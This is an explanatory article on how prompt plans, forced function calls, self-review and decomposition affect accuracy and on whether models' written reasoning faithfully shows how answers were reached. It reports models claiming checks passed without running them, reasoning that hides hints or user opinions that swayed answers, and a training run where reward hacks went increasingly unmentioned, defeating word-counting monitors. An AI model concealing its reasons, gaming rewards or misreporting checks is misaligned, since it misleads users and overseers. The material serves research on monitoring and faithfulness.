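Agents often deliver an answer by calling a function, which is a structured request to the surrounding software with the answer in one of its fields. Developers can leave the model to decide whether to call the function, or they can force a call. Fan compared a forced call with other ways of answering, using GPT-4o mini on 100 competition maths problems from the hardest level:

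| How the model answered | Accuracy | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step by step in free text | 60% | 752 |
| JSON mode without a schema | 51% | 436 |
| Long JSON schema in the prompt | 34% | 852 |
| Forced function call | 10% | 328 |

When forced to make the call, the model wrote only the call's contents, with no reasoning before it. Fan attributes the collapse to this lack of space for reasoning. That probably isn't the whole explanation, since 328 tokens is far more than a bare answer needs. The calls probably contained some working, perhaps heavily compressed. JSON mode used only about a hundred tokens more and scored 51%.

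Asking for an answer without reasoning lowered this model's score much less than forcing the call did. In a separate test, Fan prompted GPT-4o mini for JSON containing only the answer, and it scored 54%. A model can write out its reasoning despite such a prompt, but a forced call allows no text outside the call.

When the function was optional, GPT-4o mini called it in 8 of 100 responses and scored 57%. GPT-4o wrote text and also called the function in 70 of 100, and scored 57% too, about the same as in free text. A developer who needs every answer to arrive through the function can let the model reason in one turn and submit in the next. With two turns, GPT-4o mini scored 59% and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 86%, each within a point of its free-text result. GPT-4o scored 51%, against 56% in free text, a difference that could easily be chance with 100 problems.

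The forced call should therefore come after the model has done the other steps. Fan considers forced calls less risky for models with a separate reasoning channel, but the forced-call test didn't include such a model.

### Testing an instruction to answer the question

These experiments changed where the answer appeared or how the model submitted it, so they don't show whether adding "now answer the original question" to a plan improves the result. LangChain introduced its last-step rule without benchmarks, and the coding plans that Liu and colleagues tested ended with a patch, a check or a summary.

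The two-turn test comes closest to requiring a particular last step, because its second turn converts earlier reasoning into a final answer. It preserved accuracy for two of the three models but didn't improve it. The lack of improvement isn't surprising, since a model that solves a maths problem in free text normally states the answer.

A final step that answers the user's question should help more when the last result isn't what they asked for, as with the £60 bill, or when each step runs in a separate call and the last call may not otherwise receive the original question.

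A direct test would have a model carry out each plan once and save the results. The researchers would then finish each saved run in three ways:

- stop after the last working step
- add "Given these steps, answer the original question"
- add an equally long step that only restates the last result

Because the earlier work would be identical, any difference in the answers would come from the last step. The restating step would show whether the question itself helps or any extra step would do. The test should include questions whose answer is the last result and questions that need a further inference. It should also compare a single response with separate calls.

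If the answer step corrected 6% of the final responses and changed 2% from right to wrong, a test with about 390 questions would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

### Dropping the check from a coding plan

In one setting, Liu and colleagues removed validation from the standard bug-fixing plan, so the plan ended with the patch. The table lists scores for solved issues before those for unsolved ones.

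| Model | Effect on success | Overall compliance | Phase fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | Large drop | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.68 / 0.69 |
| Devstral-small | Smaller drop than without reproduction | 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.63 / 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Slight drop | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.87 / 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Lowest success of the four | 0.68 / 0.46 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

At least one of the compliance scores must be wrong. For DeepSeek-R1's unsolved issues, the three component scores are 0.20, 0.19 and 1.00, so the overall score can be at most 0.34. The error doesn't affect the fidelity scores, which are more informative here.

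Phase fidelity is a rough measure of how often the agents validated their patches without being told to. A run that contains only the three prescribed phases scores 1. Validating the patch or running the project's existing tests lowers the score to 3/4, and doing both lowers it to 3/5. No other activity seems to count against fidelity, since every model scored 1.00 when the plan included both of these steps.

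Devstral-small averaged 0.63 on solved issues, so at least three-quarters of those runs must have included validation as well as existing tests. DeepSeek-V3 almost never ran existing tests, so its 0.87 implies that it validated the patch in about half of its solved runs. Removing the validation phase from the prompt therefore didn't reliably stop the models from validating their patches.

Devstral-small did validate in most of its solved runs, which explains the small loss more simply and weakens one of Liu and colleagues' explanations. They think the model may have memorised fixes from its training data, because it could write correct patches without validation.

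GPT-5 mini did much worse without the validation phase. Liu and colleagues explain that validation lets this model find faulty patches and improve them before submitting. We can learn little about validation from DeepSeek-R1's result, because most of its runs failed early due to tool-call errors.

### Asking a model to reread its answer

A prompt can also tell the model to review its answer without running any code. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang, Xinyun Chen and colleagues found that this could make answers worse. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review. They also pointed out that some earlier reports of successful self-correction had used the correct answers, which a real user doesn't have, to decide when the model should stop revising.

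Whether a review helps depends on how often it repairs wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. Let a be the accuracy before the review, f the share of wrong answers it repairs, and h the share of right answers it spoils. Then

accuracy after review = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)f

and the review helps only if (1 − a)f is greater than ah. A model that is already accurate has few wrong answers to repair and many right ones to spoil. The table shows how many wrong answers a review has to repair to break even if it spoils 2% of the right ones.

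| Accuracy before review | Wrong answers it must repair |
| --- | --- |
| 60% | 3% |
| 80% | 8% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 95% | 38% |
| 98% | 98% |

In the GPT-4 result, the review must have changed at least 4% of the right answers to wrong ones, even if it corrected none of the wrong answers. The draft-and-revise procedure that Yakovleva and colleagues taught Qwen3-32B fixed only about 11% of the drafts that broke a rule. For a model that already follows the rule 93% of the time, introducing errors into fewer than 1% of the good drafts would cancel the gain from fixing 11% of the bad ones.

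Training can improve a model's ability to find its own mistakes. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), the researchers corrupted part of the reasoning written by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and had models continue from there. A model trained to verify solutions recovered significantly more often than the original model or one trained only to generate solutions, though planted errors may be easier to notice than the errors a model makes itself. Training only on generating solutions improved verification little and sometimes made it worse.

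What the model does during a check matters as well. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026), which proposes a way to suppress excessive checking in reasoning models, distinguishes several kinds of check:

- repeating a calculation
- testing a result against the conditions of the problem
- looking for a counterexample
- confirming that a result really is the largest or smallest possible

Suppose a model has rounded the price of a pen to 67p and got a total of £64.32. Repeating the multiplication gives the same total, because the mistake is in the method. Checking the total against the shop's offer reveals the mistake, since £64.32 at £2 per lot would be 32.16 lots. "Check that the total corresponds to a whole number of lots" is therefore a better last step than "Double-check your answer."

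### Checks that bring in new evidence

Running a test, looking up a record, or opening a finished web page gives the model new information about the problem, which rereading does not. The result can contradict the model's reasoning, however convincing that reasoning looks.

For coding agents using GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommends naming concrete checks, such as tests of the changed behaviour, type checks and builds. If a full check would use too many resources, the agent can run a minimal test instead. If it can't run any, it should explain why and describe the next best check. For visual work, the sample prompt includes instructions to render the result, inspect it for problems such as clipped or missing content, and revise it.

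A test is useful only if it tests the right thing, and some of the coding agents wrote reproduction tests that didn't. Where possible, a developer should supply the test or the criteria instead of letting the same model do the work and decide how to judge it.

For GPT-6.2, OpenAI suggests having the model confirm, before it stops, that it has dealt with every part of the request and followed through on any remaining checks. This addresses unfinished work, a common problem in long tasks, but it won't necessarily expose a wrong calculation in a response that covers everything.

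An instruction to check can also be redundant. Anthropic advises developers to remove general verification steps and phrases such as "double-check your answer" from prompts for Claude Opus 5, which already checks its own work. The company says this saves tokens without reducing quality, but gives no figures. The advice also covers older software that adds a separate verification step.

This advice is against duplicate instructions, and the model may still need a way to check its work. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 handles images best when it has tools to crop them and verify its work visually. For long autonomous tasks, Anthropic also recommends giving Claude verification tools, such as a browser for testing a user interface.

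The right amount of instruction varies by model. Anthropic's guides for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 both list verification on coding tasks among the differences from earlier versions. A developer changing models can run the same tasks with and without the checking step and compare errors and token use. If the check is a legal or business requirement, it should stay even when it doesn't improve the average answer, and software should enforce it.

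### Asking for a closing report

Liu and colleagues also tested the standard coding plan with an extra last step, which told the agent to summarize its changes before submitting its patch. Success and compliance barely changed for GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Devstral-small, which makes sense because the summary comes after the repair and validation work. Devstral-small completed 99% of the five prescribed phases on solved issues, so it must have written the summary in over 90% of those runs.

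DeepSeek-R1's success fell sharply, and it had tool-call failures on 413 of the 497 issues. Liu and colleagues conclude that even an unrelated addition to the plan can destabilise this model.

Writing the summary can't have directly caused most of these failures. R1's unsolved runs contained on average only about one and a half of the five phases (30%), so they usually ended long before the summary was due. If the added step was responsible, its presence in the prompt must have affected the model. R1 also had many such failures with the shortened plans, so its difficulty wasn't specific to summaries. A developer who adds a harmless-looking last step should still rerun the whole task, not just read the new summary.

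Anthropic notes that recent Claude models may by default go straight from one tool call to the next without a summary, and suggests asking for a short one after the task. OpenAI warns that shorthand from GPT-6.2's reasoning can end up in the final answer. In its sample prompt, OpenAI tells the model to treat that answer as the user's first look at the work, so that the answer makes sense without the earlier progress updates.

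A report can also omit information that the earlier steps got right. In OpenAI's example, a program returns the correct records, but the model's final message leaves out a required field, a citation or a caveat. OpenAI recommends testing the program's output and the message separately. The same advice applies to plans with an answer step, because the final message can be wrong even when the intermediate results are correct.

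Claude Opus 5 may refuse a prompt that asks it to write out its reasoning word for word or in a fixed format. Anthropic suggests asking instead for a brief explanation of the answer or a summary of the actions taken.

When a report includes the result of a check, the prompt should specify what counts as doing the check. Otherwise the model can respond to "confirm that the tests pass" by writing that they pass without running them. For agents that handle payments or financial records, Anthropic provides an instruction to report a check as done only if a tool result showed it before the agent acted. If the agent skipped a required check, or the result arrived too late, it has to say so. Anthropic also says that the instruction does not enforce this behavior, and recommends that a person approve every call to a tool that can move money.

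## Whether the written steps show how the answer was reached

Software can check an agent's report that the tests passed against the software's own log of tool calls, but no such log shows how a model got from a question to an answer. If a user prescribes three steps for the pens problem and the model writes "96 pens, 32 lots, £64", it has followed the plan, but it may have reached £64 before writing any of the steps.

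This can happen because the question stays in the context. In the earlier notation, the model draws its answer from P(a | q, r), which depends on the question q as well as the written reasoning r. It can reach the answer from q by some internal route and still write steps that fit that answer. Rewarding correct answers doesn't prevent this, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the steps accurately describe how the model reached the answer.

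Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, distinguish two problems. They call reasoning "ignored" if it has little effect on the answer, so the model would have answered the same with different steps or none. They call it "biased" if it was shaped by something the steps don't mention. For example, a user might remark that the pens probably bring in £60, and the model might then write steps that reach £60 without mentioning the remark. A score based on which steps appear, and in what order, can't detect either problem.

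### Three tests on the pens problem

Researchers can't observe a model's true reasoning, so they change something and see how this affects the answer. Suppose the model has written "12 × 8 = 96 pens; 96 ÷ 3 = 32 lots; 32 × £2 = £64". The table shows how three common tests would work on this response.

| Test | Change | Suggests a faithful account | Suggests an unfaithful account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
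| Cut the steps short | Keep only "96 pens" and ask for the answer immediately | The model often misses £64 | It still answers £64 |
| Insert an error | Replace 96 pens with 90 and let the model continue | £60 | £64, with no correction |
| Add a biasing hint | Add "I think it's £60" to the question | £60, with the hint given as a reason | £60, with no mention of the hint |

Cutting the steps short tests whether the model needs them. If it gives the same answer without them, it can solve the problem another way, but it may still have used the steps when it wrote them. If the answer changes, that doesn't prove the model relied on all the steps. The last step contains £64, and the model may copy that figure, so removing the step could change the answer even if the earlier steps had no effect on it.

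Inserting an error is a more direct test of whether the content of the steps matters. An answer of £60 shows that the false number affected the result. An answer of £64 could mean that the model didn't use the steps or that it corrected the error, so researchers have to check the rest of its output for a correction. The model also didn't write the edited steps, and it may rely on them more or less than on its own.

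Of the three tests, only the hint test checks whether the written steps mention something that influenced the answer. It covers a single influence that the researchers planted, so a model's steps may always mention hints and still leave out other influences. The test applies only when the hint changes the answer, because otherwise the steps have no influence from the hint to mention.

Random variation can make the disclosure rate look too low. Suppose 100 answers switch to the hinted choice when the hint is present, and 40 of those responses acknowledge the hint. The disclosure rate seems to be 40%. But if 20 of the answers would have switched on a second run even without the hint, the hint influenced only 80, and the rate is closer to 50%.

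### Sub-questions in one response or in separate calls

Radhakrishnan and colleagues used all three tests to find out whether splitting a question makes the written reasoning more faithful. They adapted the tests from work by Lanham and colleagues and by Turpin and colleagues, and compared three methods:

- With ordinary chain-of-thought, the model reasons step by step in one response and then answers.
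- With decomposition in one context, the model writes a sub-question, answers it and moves on to the next, all in one response.
- With factored decomposition, the model lists sub-questions, and each goes to a new call that can't see the original question. The model puts the answers into the remaining sub-questions and repeats the process until it has enough information. A last call then receives the original question with all the sub-questions and their answers.

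One of their questions is whether The Shins formed before Paramore. The model generates subquestions about when each band formed, gets 1996 and 2004, and answers yes. Both decomposition methods produce these steps, but they differ in whether the prompt for the call that returns "1996" includes the user's original question.

The experiment used only one model, an assistant that Anthropic fine-tuned from the same base model as Claude 1.3. Each method's prompt included worked examples based on the same 14 questions. The tests used 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four datasets: HotpotQA (yes-or-no questions only, which require combining several facts), StrategyQA (questions whose steps are implied but not stated), OpenBookQA (elementary science) and TruthfulQA (questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions). The table shows accuracy in percent.

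| Dataset | Direct answer, with examples | Chain-of-thought | Decomposition in one context | Factored decomposition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 77.0 | 87.3 | 86.7 | 83.0 |
| StrategyQA | 79.0 | 87.0 | 88.0 | 83.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 88.0 | 91.0 | 90.3 | 85.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 74.7 | 78.7 | 77.3 | 75.3 |
| Average | 79.7 | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |

Chain-of-thought scored 6.3 points higher than direct answering. Decomposition within a single context kept nearly all of that gain, while factored decomposition kept about a third. On the science questions, factored decomposition scored slightly below direct answering, though with 300 questions a gap that small could be due to chance.

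The next table gives the faithfulness results. In every row, a higher number suggests more faithful reasoning, since a smaller loss of accuracy means less hidden influence.

| Test | Chain-of-thought | Decomposition in one context | Factored decomposition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steps cut short: sensitivity score | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Error inserted: answers that changed | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
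| Correct choice is A in every example: change in accuracy | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| User suggests a wrong answer: change in accuracy | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |

The score in the top row is roughly the percentage of the time that the model's answer differs from its final one when its steps are cut short, averaged over every possible cutoff. If the model matched its final answer 78% of the time with no steps, and that rate rose steadily to 100% with all of them, the score would be 11. Starting at 59% would give a score of 20.5. So the model usually gave its final answer before it had read much of its own reasoning, though it did so least often with factored decomposition. Some early matches are luck, because half of the questions have only two choices.

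For the error test, the researchers had the same model write a mistake into one step and then regenerate everything after it. Over two-thirds of the altered samples contained an error that should almost certainly have changed the answer. Assuming the share was exactly two-thirds, the model changed its answer in at most about 14% of those cases with chain-of-thought, 43% with decomposition in one context and 50% with factored decomposition.

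In the tests with biasing contexts, none of the three methods lost much accuracy when the correct choice in every worked example was A. Radhakrishnan and colleagues attributed the small gain for factored decomposition to noise. Accuracy fell much more when the user suggested a wrong answer. In the reasoning that the researchers read, the model never mentioned either influence.

Decomposition in one context was the method most easily swayed by the suggestion. Radhakrishnan and colleagues still rank it as more faithful overall than ordinary chain-of-thought, because they put the test results on a common scale and average them. Its lead comes almost entirely from the error test, so the ranking depends on how much weight that test deserves.

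The instruction "split the question into sub-questions and answer each one" normally leads a model to write and answer all the sub-questions in one context. According to these results, such an instruction ties the answer more closely to the written steps but doesn't keep a user's opinion out of those steps.

### What isolation removes and what it costs

The call that answers "When was the band The Shins formed?" includes neither the user's guess nor the answer choices, so the guess can't affect the date it returns. The guess can still affect which sub-questions the model asks and how it combines the answers, because those calls include the original question. That probably explains why factored decomposition still lost 9.2 points. Its steps mentioned the guess's influence no more often than the other methods' steps did, but the guess had less influence under factored decomposition.

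Accuracy suffers because isolated calls lack information. The model sometimes wrote a sub-question that made no sense without the original question, and sometimes repeated it when the call couldn't answer. In other cases the sub-answers supported more than one choice, and the model didn't explain in its final answer how it chose.

Another problem with the error test is that a method scores well if a false intermediate result changes the final answer, when a user would often prefer the model to catch the mistake. An account can be faithful because the model depends on every step, but that dependence also makes each wrong step more harmful. For much the same reason, when Santos planted false results in the tax task, accuracy fell further with several workers than with one.

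The trade-off can also reverse. If the reported losses are subtracted from the normal accuracies, a wrong suggestion leaves chain-of-thought at about 65%, decomposition in one context at 57% and factored decomposition at 73%. Let s be the share of questions that come with a wrong suggestion, and assume that the rest come with none. Factored decomposition is then more accurate than chain-of-thought when

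81.8 − 9.2s > 86.0 − 21.3s

which holds if s is above about 0.35. For neutral questions, isolation costs about four points. For questions from people who often state a mistaken view, it could pay for itself in accuracy alone.

Another test in the same paper shows why less bias doesn't always mean a more faithful account. Users introduced themselves and their views before asking about philosophy, politics or language technology. If those views had no influence, the model's answers should disagree with the user about half the time. They disagreed 4.7% of the time with chain-of-thought, 5.2% with decomposition in one context and 14.7% with factored decomposition.

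But in this test the model's written steps openly discussed what the user believed and worked toward an answer that matched, so they gave a fairly accurate account of the user's influence. Factored decomposition probably did better because its sub-questions left out the user's views. Radhakrishnan and colleagues therefore don't count the result as evidence of greater faithfulness.

The experiment dates from July 2023, and its model didn't write a separate reasoning trace before answering. A current reasoning model could work through the whole question again in the final call's trace and make little use of the sub-answers. Isolation would still keep the user's guess away from the sub-questions, but the benefit might be smaller. Radhakrishnan and colleagues were unsure whether the trade-off would persist after further training, especially if the training taught a model to answer by decomposition.

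### What reasoning models disclose

A long trace gives a model more room to mention what influenced its answer. But Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) found that models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often left out what had driven their answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which summarises that result, gives disclosure rates as low as 25%.

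*Lie to Me* (2026) found the same problem in reasoning models from several families, though its extent varied widely between families. In every family, models were less likely to acknowledge hints that worked through social pressure than hints that involved breaking a rule.

The measured rate depends heavily on the grader. Claude Sonnet classified 69.7% of the responses in *Lie to Me* as acknowledging the hint, while a combination of text patterns and another language model put the figure at 82.6%. The gap was largest, at 43 percentage points, for sycophancy hints, which appeal to a wish to please the user. It was 33 points for hints that appeal to consistency. These seem to be the hints that count as social pressure, so the choice of grader may explain part of the difference between kinds of hint. The rates also can't be compared directly with the 25% from the earlier study, which used different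 models and a different grading method.

Some of the disagreement between judges is hard to avoid, because a response can mention a suggestion without stating that it affected the answer. For example, only a strict judge would call a response unfaithful for saying "You suggested B, so let me check B".

The trace and the visible answer can also differ. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports a keyword analysis in which 87.5% of traces acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of visible answers did. Keywords are a crude measure, and visible answers have less room for them because they are usually much shorter, but a 59-point gap is still too large to dismiss. A user who sees only the answer may read a list of the prescribed steps and miss the more important fact, recorded in the trace, that the model relied on a hint.

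A trace that mentions every hint could still give the wrong order of events. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* also describes a 2026 study of "Reasoning Theater". The researchers used probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity, and found models that had settled on an answer early but kept writing reasoning as if they were still working it out. If this happened with a prescribed plan, the later steps would appear in full and in order but would not affect the result. Some of that text could be a useful check on the early answer, but it should then be presented as a check and not as the reasoning that produced the answer.

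### A penalty on the reasoning text

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task as intended.

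Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that, over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model used without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These percentages measure different things, and combining them shows how misleading the text had become. Take 100 hacks at the start of training and assume that hacks increased in line with the signs of hacking:

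| | Start of training | End of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. The number of mentioned hacks fell by only about 10%, so most of the 61% drop in hacking words must come from fewer or milder words per mention, or from less talk of hacks that the model considered but didn't use. Someone monitoring the run by counting these words would have seen a large apparent improvement while the behaviour got worse.

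Google compared this with a similar run in which the process that applied the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The affected run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to others. Dragan and Popa present the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

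This effect came from training, which changed the model's weights over many updates, so it doesn't show that prescribing steps in a prompt makes a model conceal its reasons. It is more relevant to developers who train models to obey instructions about their reasoning, as Yakovleva and colleagues did. Their method acts on the reasoning text, although it doesn't penalize admissions. A developer using such a method should run a hint test before and after training to see whether disclosure has changed.

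A model with more control over its reasoning trace should be better at following a prescribed procedure there, but also at leaving things out. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, says that on the CoTControl benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its reasoning text better than any current model does. Nobody knew this when the model came out because the benchmark didn't exist yet. When the ReasonIF models ignored rules about their reasoning, that may have been a good sign that their traces were unedited.

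### Plans that agree with their answers

Checking whether an answer fits the plan written before it is much easier than checking whether the plan shows how the answer was reached. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) did the easier check in *AURAL*, on data they had made to train a speech model. For each recording, Gemini 3.5 Flash described the voice, what the speaker seemed to need, any risks, and a plan for the reply, then wrote the reply. In one example, a speaker announces a promotion in a low, heavy voice. The plan is to acknowledge that the news feels like a burden and ask what makes it daunting, and the reply does both.

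For 300 such examples, an automatic judge rated whether the reply carried out the plan. A lenient judge or plans vague enough to fit any reply could also produce high scores, so Wang and colleagues had the judge repeat the task with each plan paired with a reply from a different, randomly chosen example.

| Pairing | Fully carried out | Partly | Contradicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan with its own reply | 91.3% | 8.0% | 0.7% |
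| Plan with a random reply | 6.0% | 31.0% | 63.0% |

The 91.3% is meaningful because the control shows that the judge doesn't accept just any reply. The control also shows that a rating of "partly carried out" is weak evidence, since nearly a third of the random pairs received it. Any study of plan compliance that uses a language model as judge could add this control with little extra work.

However, a random reply is usually about something else, so the judge can often reject it on topic alone. A harder control would pair each plan with a reply to the same recording that follows a different plan, such as one that congratulates the speaker on the promotion.

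Neither control would show that the plan caused the reply. Gemini received the recording of the heavy voice before it wrote the plan or the reply, so the recording could have led separately to a sympathetic plan and a sympathetic reply. The prompt also included an instruction to write a reply that executes the plan, so one would expect the two to agree closely. To test causation, the researchers would have to change the plan to "congratulate the speaker", keep the recording the same, and have the model write a new reply. If the new reply was still sympathetic, the plan had little effect.

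Wang and colleagues' data for maths and general questions contain a clear case of steps that fit an answer without having produced it. For one experiment, Gemini shortened reasoning that another model had written but kept that model's answer, even if it was wrong. In each example, the shortened reasoning appears to lead to the answer, although the answer was written first. Such steps can still be useful for training, since a model trained on the shortened versions scored 35.4% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 29.9% for one trained on the originals.

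The finished AURAL system reasons in internal numerical states to save time. It uses written steps only in training, so its users have no steps to check.

### Changing the plan

A user can run a similar experiment, without access to the model's internals, to test whether a prescribed plan affects the answer. The plan has to lead to a different answer from the method the model would otherwise use. The original pens problem is unsuitable because an unrounded price per pen also leads to £64.

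The shop's till rule works better. If the plan in the prompt is to count the pens and multiply by the till price, the takings for 96 pens should be £63.36 at 66p, £64.32 at 67p and £65.28 at 68p. A model that doesn't follow the plan and counts groups of three will answer £64 each time. If its answers change with the price over many such variations, the plan is affecting the result.

This still doesn't show that the model went through each written step to reach the answer. It could have multiplied 96 by 67p in its trace, or without any visible text, and then written out the steps for the user. Changing an intermediate result, as in the error test, gives some evidence about whether the answer depends on the written steps.

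Separate calls give a stronger guarantee if the software passes on only what the next step needs. Suppose one call counts the pens and returns 96, and the next receives only that number and the price. The second call has no information about the boxes, so its result must depend on the 96. An auditor can rely on the software's record of what passed between the calls. The reasoning inside each call may still be unfaithful, but each call covers a much smaller part of the problem.
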